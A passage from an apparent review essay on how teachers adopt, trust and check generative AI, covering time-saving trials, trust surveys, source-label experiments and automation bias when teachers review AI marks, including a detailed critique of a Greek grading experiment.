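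Other users report smaller savings. In an NPR/Ipsos poll, most teachers who used AI for work said it saved time, but 63% put the saving at two hours a week or less (Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026)). In the UK survey, one hour and two hours were the most common answers among regular users. These estimates cover all kinds of work, including letters and reports, and come from people who chose to use AI regularly. The trials measured only preparation time, and their averages included teachers who barely used the tool.

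In the Technology Acceptance Model, adoption depends on how much time teachers think AI saves, so they might adopt it because they overestimate the saving. They might also lose interest when saved minutes don't shorten the week. Among UK teachers who used AI, 51% said it had eased their workload, but only 35% said they worked fewer hours and 55% worked the same hours. Most felt that other demands had taken up the time. In the UK, 9% said AI had increased their workload, and in Gallup's 2026 poll, 7% of users said they lost time by using it (Utecht, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*).

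### When students notice the difference

Both English trials assessed resources without measuring their effects on students. In Turkey, University of Pennsylvania researchers did measure effects on students, and found some harm. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes their experiment in a chain of private schools in spring 2025, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. For ten weeks, a randomly chosen group of teachers had a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum, which they used mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams.

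These teachers' students enjoyed their classes less than the comparison group did, and found them duller and less important. The drop was modest, but larger when the teacher had already used AI heavily. Average achievement did not change, but among teachers whose students had lower marks beforehand, students' confidence and external exam scores fell.

The study's lead author, Alp Sungu, suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft, while weaker ones hand it out unchanged. If so, the role teachers give AI may matter more after adoption than before it. This is a guess, since the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials. They also used students' earlier marks to identify weaker teachers, and low marks can reflect the students as much as the teacher.

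The Turkish result doesn't invalidate the English ones. In the Turkish experiment, as in the Aila trial, the comparison group could use other AI tools, so it tested access to one more assistant. The teachers and the uses also differed. But resources that look as good to a judge may produce a duller lesson, perhaps because, as Sungu argues, they lose the teacher's voice. Neither English trial measured what pupils thought of the lessons, as far as the EEF and NFER descriptions show.

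### Materials and advice

*Making ChatGPT Work For Me*, by Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder, is a qualitative study of 24 US public-school teachers. Keppler and Snyder (2024) summarise their research for general readers in *Teachers who leverage AI for guidance and lesson plans feel more effective*. They distinguish teachers who only had AI produce materials, such as plans and quizzes, from teachers who also asked it how to teach a concept better. Only the second group felt that AI made them more productive.

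A teacher planning a fractions lesson might ask AI to "write eight problems on dividing by a fraction". Or she might ask, "My class can follow the rule but can't say why it works. What should I try?" The second request involves AI more in her decisions about how to teach, though she can still ignore the answer.

Related papers by the same researchers offer a reason for the difference. Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder's *Backwards Planning with Generative AI* distinguishes using AI for individual tasks from using it for planning. *The Teacher's Knapsack* (Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder, 2024) argues that teachers gain less from speeding up their existing tasks than from replacing some of them with others. For example, a teacher who has always set a worksheet could use AI to produce it faster, or she could consider what would work better and have AI write a set of matching cards that she would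 never have had time to make.

This does not necessarily contradict the ChatGPT trial, in which teachers saved 31% of their preparation time with fairly ordinary requests for questions and quizzes. The trial measured time, while the 24 teachers described how productive they felt. A teacher may save 25 minutes on quizzes, lose them to a meeting and feel no more productive.

In Keppler and colleagues' study, teachers who gave AI a larger role felt they gained more. Similarly, Dai and colleagues' participants found AI more useful if they gave it more autonomy. Nobody assigned these roles in either study, so teachers who were already pleased with ChatGPT may have gone on to ask it for advice, while those disappointed by its worksheets may have seen no reason to.

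Many other factors are also associated with higher use. In the UK survey, 87% of teachers under 35 used AI for teaching-related tasks, compared with 62% of those over 55. Teachers in independent schools were more likely to have had training than those in state schools (61% against 41%). In the United States, RAND found in 2023–24 that teachers in higher-poverty schools were less likely to use AI. A younger teacher with training may see AI differently and use it more, without one causing the other.

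Few schools tell teachers what role to give AI. In Gallup's early 2026 survey of 2,069 US teachers, 18% had received formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI, 48% had received only informal guidance, and 34% had received none. Nearly half of UK teachers said their school had no written AI policy.

A trial could directly test how the perceived role affects adoption. Researchers would give two groups of teachers the same tool, describe it to one group as something that writes lessons and to the other as something that improves the lessons they already have, and compare how often each group used it. The tool would have to do both jobs well. If it couldn't open last year's slides, for example, teachers would have little reason to use it on their old lessons, however it was described.

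## What makes teachers trust or distrust AI

Trust in AI is an attitude, so it doesn't show how much a teacher relies on AI in practice. Most research on teachers has measured trust, usually by asking how much they agree with a list of statements.

### What the questionnaires ask

In *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define trust as a willingness to rely on AI and accept the risks, in the belief that it can reliably improve education. In their account, people distrust AI when they see it as unreliable, harmful or in conflict with their teaching goals.

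Their questionnaire measured trust more broadly. University instructors rated their agreement with six statements about trust, such as "GenAI can make college instructors more efficient", and six about distrust. The distrust statements covered the accuracy of AI's output, but most were about students, such as whether AI weakens their skills or limits their creativity. None of the twelve statements covered whether the instructor would use an AI answer without checking it, so an instructor could agree with every trust statement and still check all of AI's output.

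Other researchers measure trust differently. Wijaya, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Profile Analysis of AI Literacy and Trust in Mathematics Teachers*, combined questions about accepting AI with questions about fearing it. Velli and Zafiropoulos (2024), in *Factors That Affect the Acceptance of Educational AI Tools by Greek Teachers*, defined trust by how reliable people think a system is. A teacher rated "high trust" in one study might therefore get an average score in another.

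### Instructors at one American university

Lyu and colleagues surveyed instructors at a university on the US East Coast in March 2024. The provost's office invited about 1,000 instructors, and 178 gave complete answers. About 83% were somewhat or very familiar with generative AI, but for each teaching task listed, between 64% and 76% had never used it. Many were therefore rating their trust in something they had little experience using for their work.

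People with high trust tended to have low distrust, but some instructors scored above the group's midpoint on both. Lyu and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are separate attitudes that can coexist. The wording of the statements may explain much of this overlap, since a person can believe both that AI saves lecturers time and that it harms students. One instructor who scored high on both had ChatGPT summarise census data for a class, checked a sample of the figures and found that it did well on simple questions. The same instructor worried that some students would pass off AI's work as their own.

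Some instructors distrusted AI without having used it. One wrote "I forbid its use in my classes" and "I have no experience with it". Another, asked for positive examples, replied that there were none and that AI "does not belong here". Lyu and colleagues call this "blind distrust". That seems fair for the first instructor, but the second may have had reasons they didn't give in the survey. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this distrust well, because instructors with low trust and high distrust were nearly as familiar with AI as the average respondent (3.86 against 3.96).

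Others gave reasons that had little to do with AI's accuracy. They objected to the energy and water it uses, to companies training it on scholars' and artists' work without permission, and to the way it smooths out differences in dialect.

At the other extreme, one instructor compared AI to libraries, computers and the internet, and thought that failing to use it fully was as misguided as ignoring those. Many of the instructors who trusted AI held what Lyu and colleagues call a "trust, but verify" position. The instructor with the census data is one example. Another asked for a lesson plan and got a "skeleton" to start from, but still had to find the materials. The researchers do not count how many instructors held each view, and nobody observed the instructors checking AI's output.

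Trust also varied with the level people taught. Instructors who taught only undergraduates averaged 2.62 on the five-point trust scale, compared with 3.15 for those who taught only graduate students and 3.39 for those who taught both. Undergraduate instructors may trust AI less because undergraduate essays are easier for it to write.

### Whether trust leads to use

Some researchers have extended the Technology Acceptance Model by treating trust as one reason why people expect a technology to be useful. A teacher who doubts AI's answer keys won't expect an AI quiz to save her time, since she will have to check every problem herself. Velli and Zafiropoulos surveyed 342 Greek schoolteachers to test this idea. Those who trusted AI tools more also found them more useful, and usefulness was the strongest predictor of whether they intended to use them. Teachers who favoured active, student-centred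 lessons were more likely to trust the tools. The survey dates from 2024 or earlier, when AI was still new to Greek schools, and it measured intentions rather than actual use.

Trust may matter less once teachers have started using AI. Hsieh, Bali and Li (2025), in *Untangling pathways from digital instructional leadership to AI pedagogy*, surveyed 842 schoolteachers in Taiwan who had all used AI in class. Teachers who had integrated AI further into their work also reported more "AI pedagogy", meaning that they chose and applied AI tools thoughtfully to improve teaching. The researchers expected this link to be stronger among teachers who trusted AI more, but found no such difference. However, the survey excluded teachers who had never used AI in class, some of whom may have avoided it because they distrusted it.

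Hsieh and colleagues also cite Ryan's argument that "trust in AI" is a form of reliance, because AI has no feelings or moral responsibility and so can't be trusted as a person can. This may be right philosophically, but treating trust and reliance as the same thing in research on teachers would hide cases where a teacher's opinion of AI differs from their use of it.

In May 2024, Wijaya and colleagues surveyed 469 mathematics teachers in Qinghai, a province in western China, who had attended workshops on AI the previous summer and had used it in their teaching since. They sorted the teachers into five profiles by trust in AI and by AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skill to understand, evaluate and use it. The largest profile, with 269 teachers, was fairly high on both. More worryingly, teachers in the profiles with more literacy and trust reported depending more on AI, and rated their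 own confidence, problem-solving, critical thinking, creativity and collaboration lower.

A survey taken once can't show that literacy and trust caused the dependency and the weaker skills, though Wijaya and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. A teacher unsure of her own problem-solving may turn to AI and come to trust it because it helps, in which case the low confidence came first. The teachers were also unusually young, averaging about 24, and only 20 were in the two lowest profiles.

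The researchers adapted their measure of dependency from psychiatric descriptions of compulsive behaviour. It covers feelings of vulnerability, worries about performance and a need for outside approval, but not how often a teacher let AI decide something. The published test statistics also correspond to four groups and 361 teachers, not five groups and 469, so it is unclear which teachers the comparison covered.

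### Changing the name on the work

Experiments that keep a text the same and change only its stated author can show the direction of cause and effect better than surveys. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) reports one that Mertens and colleagues ran with teachers. They randomly labelled AI-written feedback as the work of AI or of a teacher. Teachers rated the feedback labelled as AI's less credible, useful and fair, and 73% preferred the version labelled as a teacher's. Explaining how the AI produced its output made no difference to their ratings.

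Jacobsen and colleagues gave each of 273 trainee teachers in Germany one unlabelled comment on a badly written learning goal about right-angled triangles. Education experts, fellow trainees and ChatGPT had each written ten of the comments. The trainees guessed who had written theirs, rated it and then rewrote the goal. Of those given a ChatGPT comment, 36% identified its source correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three options. Among them, those who thought a fellow trainee had written the comment rated it 1.22 points more useful on a ten-point scale than those who recognised it as AI's. This could be prejudice against AI, but trainees may instead have guessed AI because they found the comment unhelpful. The earlier experiment ruled out that second explanation for its own results by assigning labels at random.

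The trainees' beliefs about the author had no detectable link with how many of the author's suggestions they used. They adopted 52% of the AI's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the fellow trainees', and only the quality of the feedback predicted how many they adopted. But the researchers had told the trainees to carry out the suggestions rather than their own ideas, which left them little room to act on any distrust. Teachers may not act on distrust even when they have a free choice. In a marking experiment described by PsyPost, a psychology news site, teachers rated an AI marker below a human colleague yet left more of the AI's harsh marks uncorrected.

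These experiments compare AI with people. No experiment seems to have given teachers identical AI output while describing the software to some as an assistant and to others as an expert or a colleague. The effect of AI's perceived role on trust is therefore largely untested, although schools and companies routinely call AI an assistant.

The nearest evidence comes from groups other than teachers. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a finding by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) that people's beliefs about an AI affected how trustworthy they found it, and suggest a similar test that varies how the AI's motives are described. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge faulty arguments, labelled text as "Human", "AI", "Human+AI" or "AI+Human". People trusted "Human+AI" text more than "AI" text, but they trusted "AI+Human" text no more than "AI" text. Putting the human first may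 have suggested that a person was in charge. When the two mixed labels were compared directly, there was a clear difference in how people evaluated the text overall, but not in how much they trusted it.

People in that experiment trusted unlabelled text about as little as text labelled "AI", so the human label may have raised trust more than the AI label lowered it.

Labeling text as AI-generated does not always reduce trust in it. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), people rated text by humans and by ChatGPT as equally competent and trustworthy, even when they could see that it came from ChatGPT. In MIT Media Lab's *Same Feedback, Different Source*, an experiment with 148 learners, those who knew their feedback came from AI rated it as highly useful but put less effort into their work than those who believed a person was involved. Learners who were told a person wrote the feedback but doubted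 it did worse than those told openly that it came from AI, which could be a risk for schools that send out AI comments under a teacher's name.

### Human and AI lesson plans without the author's name

Teachers might distrust AI lesson plans because they are labelled as AI or because the plans are worse. *Connecting Feedback to Choice* (Sarkar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed the label. Between March and July 2024, 16 US mathematics educators with more than ten years' experience compared 529 pairs of lesson plans, marked only "Version A" and "Version B". Professional curriculum designers had written some of the plans. The others came from GPT-4, with instructions tailored to the task, and LLaMA-2, an open model the researchers had trained further on expert plans.

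The table shows how often the educators chose the human plan.

| Part of the plan | Human plan over GPT-4 | Human plan over LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 64.1% | 56.8% |
| Main tasks | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| Cool-down (closing activity) | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| Plan as a whole | 63.6% | 55.8% |

Educators preferred the human plans overall, so at that time they had reasons other than the label to doubt AI's plans. They praised the human plans for getting students to talk and work together, and for supporting students with disabilities and those still learning English. But they preferred AI's closing activities, which they found well structured.

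The educators' preferences also changed with the students' age. They clearly preferred the human plans for elementary school, but chose GPT-4's plans slightly more often for middle school (54.5%) and LLaMA-2's more often for high school (59.2%).

The comparison was not quite even. The AI models wrote each plan for a particular title and set of objectives, while the researchers searched a database for a human plan that closely matched, so some human plans may have fitted the objectives less well. Some of the educators may also have recognised the human plans, which came from public sources such as Illustrative Mathematics. Both AI models are now long out of date, so the percentages don't show how teachers would judge today's plans.

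In other comparisons, AI also did better on some parts of the work than on others. *Bots and Beginners* compared social studies plans by AI and by trainee teachers. The AI plans were clearer and better structured, and many participants said they would rather use them in class, but the trainees' plans were often more creative and went deeper into the history. *Flawed but Memorable* (2026) summarises an experiment by Lee and Song in which elementary teachers preferred AI's explanations of simple programming ideas and human explanations of harder ones, such as loops. The teachers had trouble telling the two apart. In *Comparing generative AI and expert feedback to students’ writing*, 89 student teachers who didn't know the source judged feedback from an early ChatGPT model useful for 59% of essays, and experts' feedback useful for 88%.

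Teachers who judged AI only by its work would trust it for some tasks and not for others. A questionnaire that gives each teacher a single trust score can't show this.

### How good and bad output changes trust

People lower their trust after poor answers, as Lyu and colleagues note from earlier research. One lecturer in China relied on AI less once its ideas became repetitive, and the instructor with the census data had more confidence in ChatGPT after checking its figures. Good work can also win over people who are wary of its source. In *Quality counts?*, 173 university students found feedback less trustworthy when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than an educator. They still rated feedback with worked examples higher than feedback without them, whatever the label.

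But people also respond to features of feedback that have little to do with its quality. Jacobsen and colleagues' trainees rated comments with a more positive tone as fairer and more useful, though they didn't adopt more of the suggestions. ChatGPT's comments scored highest for tone. The trainees also tended to assume that longer comments came from an expert, so a chatbot that writes warmly and at length could gain more trust than its advice deserves.

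Trust can also shift as people get used to a tool, or as its reputation changes. *What a difference a year makes* compared trainee teachers who used AI to plan elementary mathematics lessons in 2024 with a new group in 2025. The 2025 group was more cautious about using it to generate ideas. Because the groups were different people, the comparison doesn't show that any individual's trust fell, and the 2025 group's courses may have warned them about AI.

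A mistake can lower a teacher's trust only if she notices it. If an answer key gives 3/8 for 3/4 ÷ 1/2, a student who wrote 3/2 will probably complain, and the teacher will be more careful with the next key. If a lesson plan introduces the rule too early, the class may seem slow that day, and she may blame the students or herself. She might then go on trusting AI's plans more than its answer keys, even if the plans are worse. Similarly, a lecturer who checks ten census figures and finds them correct has learned something about AI's accuracy on census figures but very little about whether it can pace a lesson.

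## Whether teachers catch the AI's marking errors

A teacher who reviews an AI mark can correct an error only if she notices it and is willing to change the mark. Logs like those Borchers and colleagues studied can't show how often this happens, so researchers have tested teachers with marks that the researchers know are wrong.

### A wrong mark of 5 out of 10

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran such an experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. They invited teachers through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums. The survey typically took about seven minutes, and they gave €0.50 to charity for each one completed.

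Each teacher saw one student's exercise in a subject close to their own, such as mathematics, science or Ancient Greek. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the survey attributed at random to a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The teacher then gave their own mark from 0 to 10.

The mark of 5 was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four of the five answers right and deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had one answer right and deserved 2. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of four groups, one for each combination of the two versions of the work and the two sources for the mark.

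Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the right one. They call this the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Suppose a student solves four of the five problems on a fractions quiz, which should earn 8 out of 10, but the software gives 5. A teacher who raises the mark to 8 has a gap of 0. A teacher who raises it to 7 or 9 has a gap of 1, and one who leaves it at 5 has a gap of |5 − 8| = 3.

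| Version | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (work deserved 8) | 1.386 | 1.586 | 0.302 |
| Lenient (work deserved 2) | 1.942 | 1.818 | −0.120 |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 1.386 points under the colleague's label and 0.302 points (22%) wider under the AI label, a statistically significant difference. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

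Teachers also left much of the error uncorrected, even though the right answer was on the screen. The harsh mark was three points too low. On average, teachers closed about 54% of that gap when they thought a colleague had given the mark and about 47% when they thought an AI had.

### Why the averages differ by only 0.2

The two averages for the harsh version, 1.586 and 1.386, are only 0.2 apart. The 0.302 figure comes from a regression that compares teachers of similar subjects in the same county and adjusts for their gender, age, education, experience and how generously they marked a sample exercise at the start of the survey.

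Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but small differences remain by chance. For example, if the AI group had a slightly larger share of generous markers, they would have raised the 5 further towards 8 and hidden part of the label's effect. Comparing teachers within the same subject and county increased the estimate to 0.264, and the other adjustments brought it to about 0.3. It is unclear which differences between the groups mattered most.

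The 22% comes from dividing the adjusted difference by an unadjusted average. The raw averages give 14%. The regression's margin of error runs from about 0.10 to 0.50, which includes the raw difference of 0.2, so it is safest to say that the AI label lowered a student's mark by a few tenths of a point out of 10. That is a small loss on one exercise, but the losses will add up if the software underrates the same student's work all year.

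### Lenient marks

In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) reports that teachers corrected generous marks "equally well" whether they were labelled as coming from a machine or a person. Teachers did treat the two alike, but they corrected both badly, closing only about 35% to 40% of the gap to the correct mark, less than for harsh marks. Many may have been reluctant to take points away from a student who already had them.

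The result for lenient marks is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about −0.63 to 0.41, so the AI label could have widened the gap by 0.3 here too without the experiment detecting it. The evidence that the label's effect differs between harsh and lenient marks comes from a further analysis, in which Goulas and colleagues combined the two versions and found a significantly larger effect for harsh marks.

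The public plan for the experiment, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), does not distinguish between harsh and lenient marks. It describes a study of 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, that would measure how close teachers came to the first marker's grade rather than to the fair one. The change of measure hardly matters for marks between 5 and 8, since each point closer to 5 is a point further from 8. Separating the harsh and lenient versions matters more, because averaging the two effects would give a difference of only about 0.1. But the researchers had to write the harsh and lenient exercises before showing them to anyone, so they can't have invented the distinction after seeing the results.

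### Low ratings and uncorrected marks

After giving their own mark, the teachers rated the first marker's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they themselves understood the reasons for the mark. On a scale from −5 to +5, they rated the AI lower than the colleague, by around two points on several questions in the lenient version. At the end of the survey, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they tended to think that letting it grade was ethically unacceptable (−1.33).

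Teachers who thought less of the AI let more of its harsh marks stand. Megalokonomou told Dolan, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." The teachers trusted the AI less but relied on it more, at least when its mark was too low, so the title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is misleading.

Goulas and colleagues explain this by perceived ability, arguing that a strict mark made the AI look competent, so teachers left it alone. Their statistics don't clearly support this. To estimate how much of the label's effect runs through the ability rating, they in effect multiply the label's effect on the rating by the rating's relationship with the gap. For harsh marks, the result is positive (0.218, about 73% of the total effect). But teachers gave the AI lower ability ratings than the colleague, so the label's effect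 on the rating should be negative. The product can then be positive only if the rating's relationship with the gap is negative too, which would mean that teachers who thought the marker more able left smaller gaps, whereas the explanation requires them to have left larger ones.

Goulas and colleagues report that teachers saw the human marker as more competent in both versions, but also that the AI label was associated with higher perceived competence. Both statements can be right only if the statistical adjustments reversed the direction of the first result. It is safer to conclude that the AI label changed how teachers marked and that nobody yet knows why.

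The order of the questions adds to the uncertainty. Goulas and colleagues asked for the mark first so that the rating questions wouldn't influence it. But a teacher who has just left a 5 unchanged may rate the marker more highly to justify that decision, in which case the decision affects the rating. Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive. The five ratings also overlap heavily, so ability appears to explain 73% of the effect and responsibility 47%, which add up to more than 100%.

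### Who left the harsh marks alone

The AI label had a larger effect on some teachers than on others. For harsh marks, the label widened the gap by 0.463 among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 among humanities teachers and 0.486 among those who rated their technological skills highly. The effect was small and could have been zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their skills lower. Teaching experience made no significant difference.

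Megalokonomou went beyond the evidence in Monash University's announcement by concluding that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The study grouped teachers by age, training and confidence, none of which shows whether a teacher promotes AI or uses it for marking. The "younger" teachers were everyone below the median age of 51, so they included many people with twenty years in the classroom. The median rating for technological skill was 4 out of 5, so the less confident half included people who were fairly confident. Goulas and colleagues also warn that the margins of error overlap for some of the comparisons between groups, including age.

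The results for humanities teachers are easier to explain. They often mark work without an answer key, so they may be more used to treating another marker's view as information. In this experiment, however, they had the same list of right and wrong answers as everyone else.

The teachers in the sample were older and more highly educated than Greek schoolteachers as a whole. Their average age was about 50, compared with 40 nationally, and 8% had doctorates, compared with about 2%. If the differences between groups are real, having more older teachers would make the average effect look smaller than it is nationally, while having more teachers with doctorates would make it look larger.

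### What one exercise can show

The list of right and wrong answers makes the experiment unusually clean, because a teacher had only to count the right answers to see that 5 was too low. But those who left the mark alone may have noticed the error and decided not to act on it, perhaps because they assumed that the marker knew something they didn't. Despite the paper's title, the experiment is better evidence that teachers are reluctant to overrule an AI than that they fail to see its errors. Teachers marking essays would have no such list, so they would also have to find the errors.

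Some teachers may not have thought that 8 was the fair mark, which is right only if the five answers are worth two points each and nothing else counts. In their written comments, teachers mentioned learning difficulties, family circumstances and lessons missed through illness, which suggests that some normally consider more than the answers when marking. Goulas and colleagues got similar results when they moved the fair mark up and down by one point, so the comparison between labels doesn't depend on the exact figure, although the average gap does.

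Every group saw a 5 before marking the exercise. The experiment can therefore show that an AI's harsh mark lowered teachers' marks more than a colleague's did, but not how far either moved them from the mark they would have given alone. It also can't separate the effect of the marker's strictness from that of the student's level, because the harsh mark always went to a strong student and the lenient one to a weak student.

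Each teacher also judged only one imaginary exercise, and no student could respond to the mark. In a real class, a student who gets 5 for work that deserves 8 has good reason to complain, while one who gets 5 for work that deserves 2 will probably keep quiet. Schools might therefore eventually catch the harsh errors rather than the generous ones, though only when students know that the mark is wrong and feel able to say so. Megalokonomou told Dolan that real teachers use the same AI tools repeatedly. They could learn from the tools' mistakes, or become so used to the tools that they stop checking.

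### Which way AI marks go wrong

Teachers' deference to harsh marks matters more if AI often marks too harshly, but its marks are often too generous on average. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes a test in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays under four sets of instructions. In most cases the AI's average mark was higher than the human markers'. But it tended to mark weak essays higher than people did and strong essays lower, and it agreed with them most on essays in the middle.

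The same pattern appeared in the Greek experiment, where a mark of 5 out of 10 was too low for a strong student and too high for a weak one. An AI can mark generously on average and still mark the best students too low. If teachers behave as the Greek teachers did, they are less likely to restore those students' marks. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, also found that AI models scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did.

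Other tests have found AI marking too generous or too harsh. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent marked handwritten university exams. Its totals correlated with the human ones at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern, but were 0.68 marks higher on average. The correlation can be high despite such an error because adding the same amount to every mark doesn't change it. Students just above or below a grade boundary are the most affected. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the AI often found real mistakes in mathematical proofs but penalised them more heavily than human markers did. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of the solutions, while the AI and the graduate assistants agreed on 67%.

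Whether an AI tool marks too strictly or too generously seems to vary with the model, the subject and the marking criteria, so a teacher can't assume either of an unfamiliar tool.

### Markers who prefer a strict AI

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), eleven university teaching assistants marked 703 student essays in economics with an AI tool that Lu, Ju and colleagues had built. The tool checked each essay against a detailed rubric and showed the assistant its judgement on whether the student had met each item. The assistants reversed 11.3% of these judgements and approved the rest.

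Whether changing 11.3% of the AI's judgements was enough depends on how often the AI was wrong. Lu and colleagues had an expert judge 60 of the essays independently, and a scorer that used the same method as the tool agreed with the expert on 84.6% of the items. If the expert was right and the sample was typical, the AI was wrong on about 15 items in 100 and the assistants changed about 11. They would then have missed at least four of every 15 errors, and more if some of their changes were mistaken. This comparison is rough because one expert can be wrong and Lu and colleagues did not match the expert's judgements to the assistants' changes.

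The assistants noticed that the AI tended to mark more strictly than they did, and they preferred that. If it said a point was missing, they could look for it in the essay, but if it wrongly said the point was there, one assistant said, "I might skip over something." This preference is sensible as long as the assistants do look. The Greek teachers didn't have to look, because the list told them which answers were right, but they still restored only part of the mark. They had a finished total in front of them, which may be harder to dispute than the single rubric items the assistants worked through.

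### A machine's suspicion

An AI report can also lead teachers to give a lower mark even when it doesn't suggest a mark. In the experiment in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, 214 university teachers read the same Chinese course paper on online education. They also saw a report from a made-up detection tool, which gave the share written by AI as either 7% or 87%. For some teachers, the report also had four sentences highlighted in red and a request for a manual review.

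| Report | Average mark out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 73.3 |
| 7%, red highlighting | 71.9 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 60.6 |
| 87%, red highlighting | 51.6 |

Marks for the same paper differed by almost 22 points between the first group and the last. Some of this gap may have been deliberate, since a teacher who believes a student didn't write the paper has a reason to give it less credit. But teachers also thought the writing itself was worse and less logically structured. Their rating of its language fell from 5.73 to 2.89 on a seven-point scale, although every sentence was the same.

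The experiment can't show whether the teachers missed an error, because the detection figure was invented and they had no way to check it. It also used an extreme contrast, and only 16 of the 214 teachers had ever used a detection or AI plagiarism tool. Teachers who see such reports every week may be more sceptical of them. The study shows that the detection figure affected teachers' judgements beyond the question it was supposed to answer, an effect a teacher would find hard to notice in her own marking.

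### The arithmetic of over-reliance

The Greek experiment compared an AI's advice with a colleague's. To measure how much harm wrong advice does, researchers also need to know how people would have done without advice. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how people did with and without advice, and its results show that a rate of over-reliance can be misleading when that comparison is missing.

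They recruited 47 trained tutors and, through the survey website Prolific, 48 lay people. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student well after a maths problem. They were all first taught that good praise is sincere and specific, and credits the student's effort rather than talent, so "Good job" would fail. Two senior tutors had labelled the examples beforehand, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

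Each person judged five sets of 20 examples. One set came without AI, and the other four came with a verdict from GPT-4, either on its own or with a written explanation, highlighted text or both. Chen and colleagues selected the examples so that the AI was right on 16 of the 20 in each set. They also made sure its first five verdicts were right, so that people wouldn't lose confidence in it early on.

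A wrong answer counted as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong, and as under-reliance if the AI was right. The table shows how often people were wrong on the examples the AI got right and on those it got wrong, both without AI and when shown only the AI's verdict.

| Examples | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI verdict | Lay people, no AI | Lay people, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (4 of 20) | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
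| AI right (16 of 20) | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| All 20 | 30.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.8% |

The tutors' over-reliance rate was 66%, meaning they made the same mistake as GPT-4 in 66% of the cases where its verdict was wrong. This includes mistakes they would have made without seeing the verdict. With no AI, they got 51.6% of the same kind of example wrong, so the examples GPT-4 got wrong were hard for people too. Seeing the wrong verdict added about 14 percentage points to the tutors' error rate, so most of the 66% would have happened without it.

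Without AI, the tutors got 48.4% of these examples right. The AI's wrong verdicts lowered that by 14.4 points, so the tutors lost about three in ten of the answers they would otherwise have got right. This assumes that a wrong verdict never led anyone to the right answer by making them suspicious.

The tutors also rejected good advice. When the AI was right, they were still wrong 20.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% without its advice. Correct advice therefore prevented fewer than one in five of their mistakes. Lay people followed it more often, so it prevented about four in ten of theirs.

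The tutors' gains and losses nearly cancelled out across a full set of 20 examples. They made an average of 2.64 mistakes instead of 2.06 on the four examples that the AI got wrong, and 3.30 instead of 4.02 on the 16 that it got right. Their total fell from 6.08 mistakes to 5.94, which raised their accuracy from 69.6% to 70.3%. Someone who copied the AI every time would have got 80% right, despite being over-reliant on all four wrong verdicts.

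A low rate of over-reliance is therefore not enough to show that people are using AI well. How often they should overrule it depends on how often it is right compared with them, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A teacher who marks fractions better than the software should overrule it more often than a teacher who marks them worse, though both are still answerable for the marks.

When the AI's verdict came with a written reason, the tutors' error rate rose to 75.0% on examples the AI had marked incorrectly and fell to 15.6% on those it had marked correctly. The reasons seem to have made both correct and incorrect verdicts more persuasive. Highlighting the relevant words had no clear effect on either error rate.

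Chen and colleagues call their tutors experienced and conclude that expertise led them to distrust good advice. But the tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they judged praise no better than the lay people did. The two groups also differed in age, training and how the researchers had recruited them, so something other than expertise may explain the tutors' resistance. The tutors spent an average of about six seconds on each example of praise with a bare verdict. Teachers marking essays have more to read, more at stake and more than two possible marks to choose from.

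The results still fit the Greek ones. Both groups of educators gave up part of a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it. But every teacher in the Greek experiment saw a suggested mark, so it lacks the comparison that makes Chen and colleagues' figures interpretable. If teachers shown no mark had also averaged 6.5 for work that deserved 8, the suggested 5 would have had little effect, but if they had averaged 8, it would have accounted for nearly the whole gap.

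### Two trials without results

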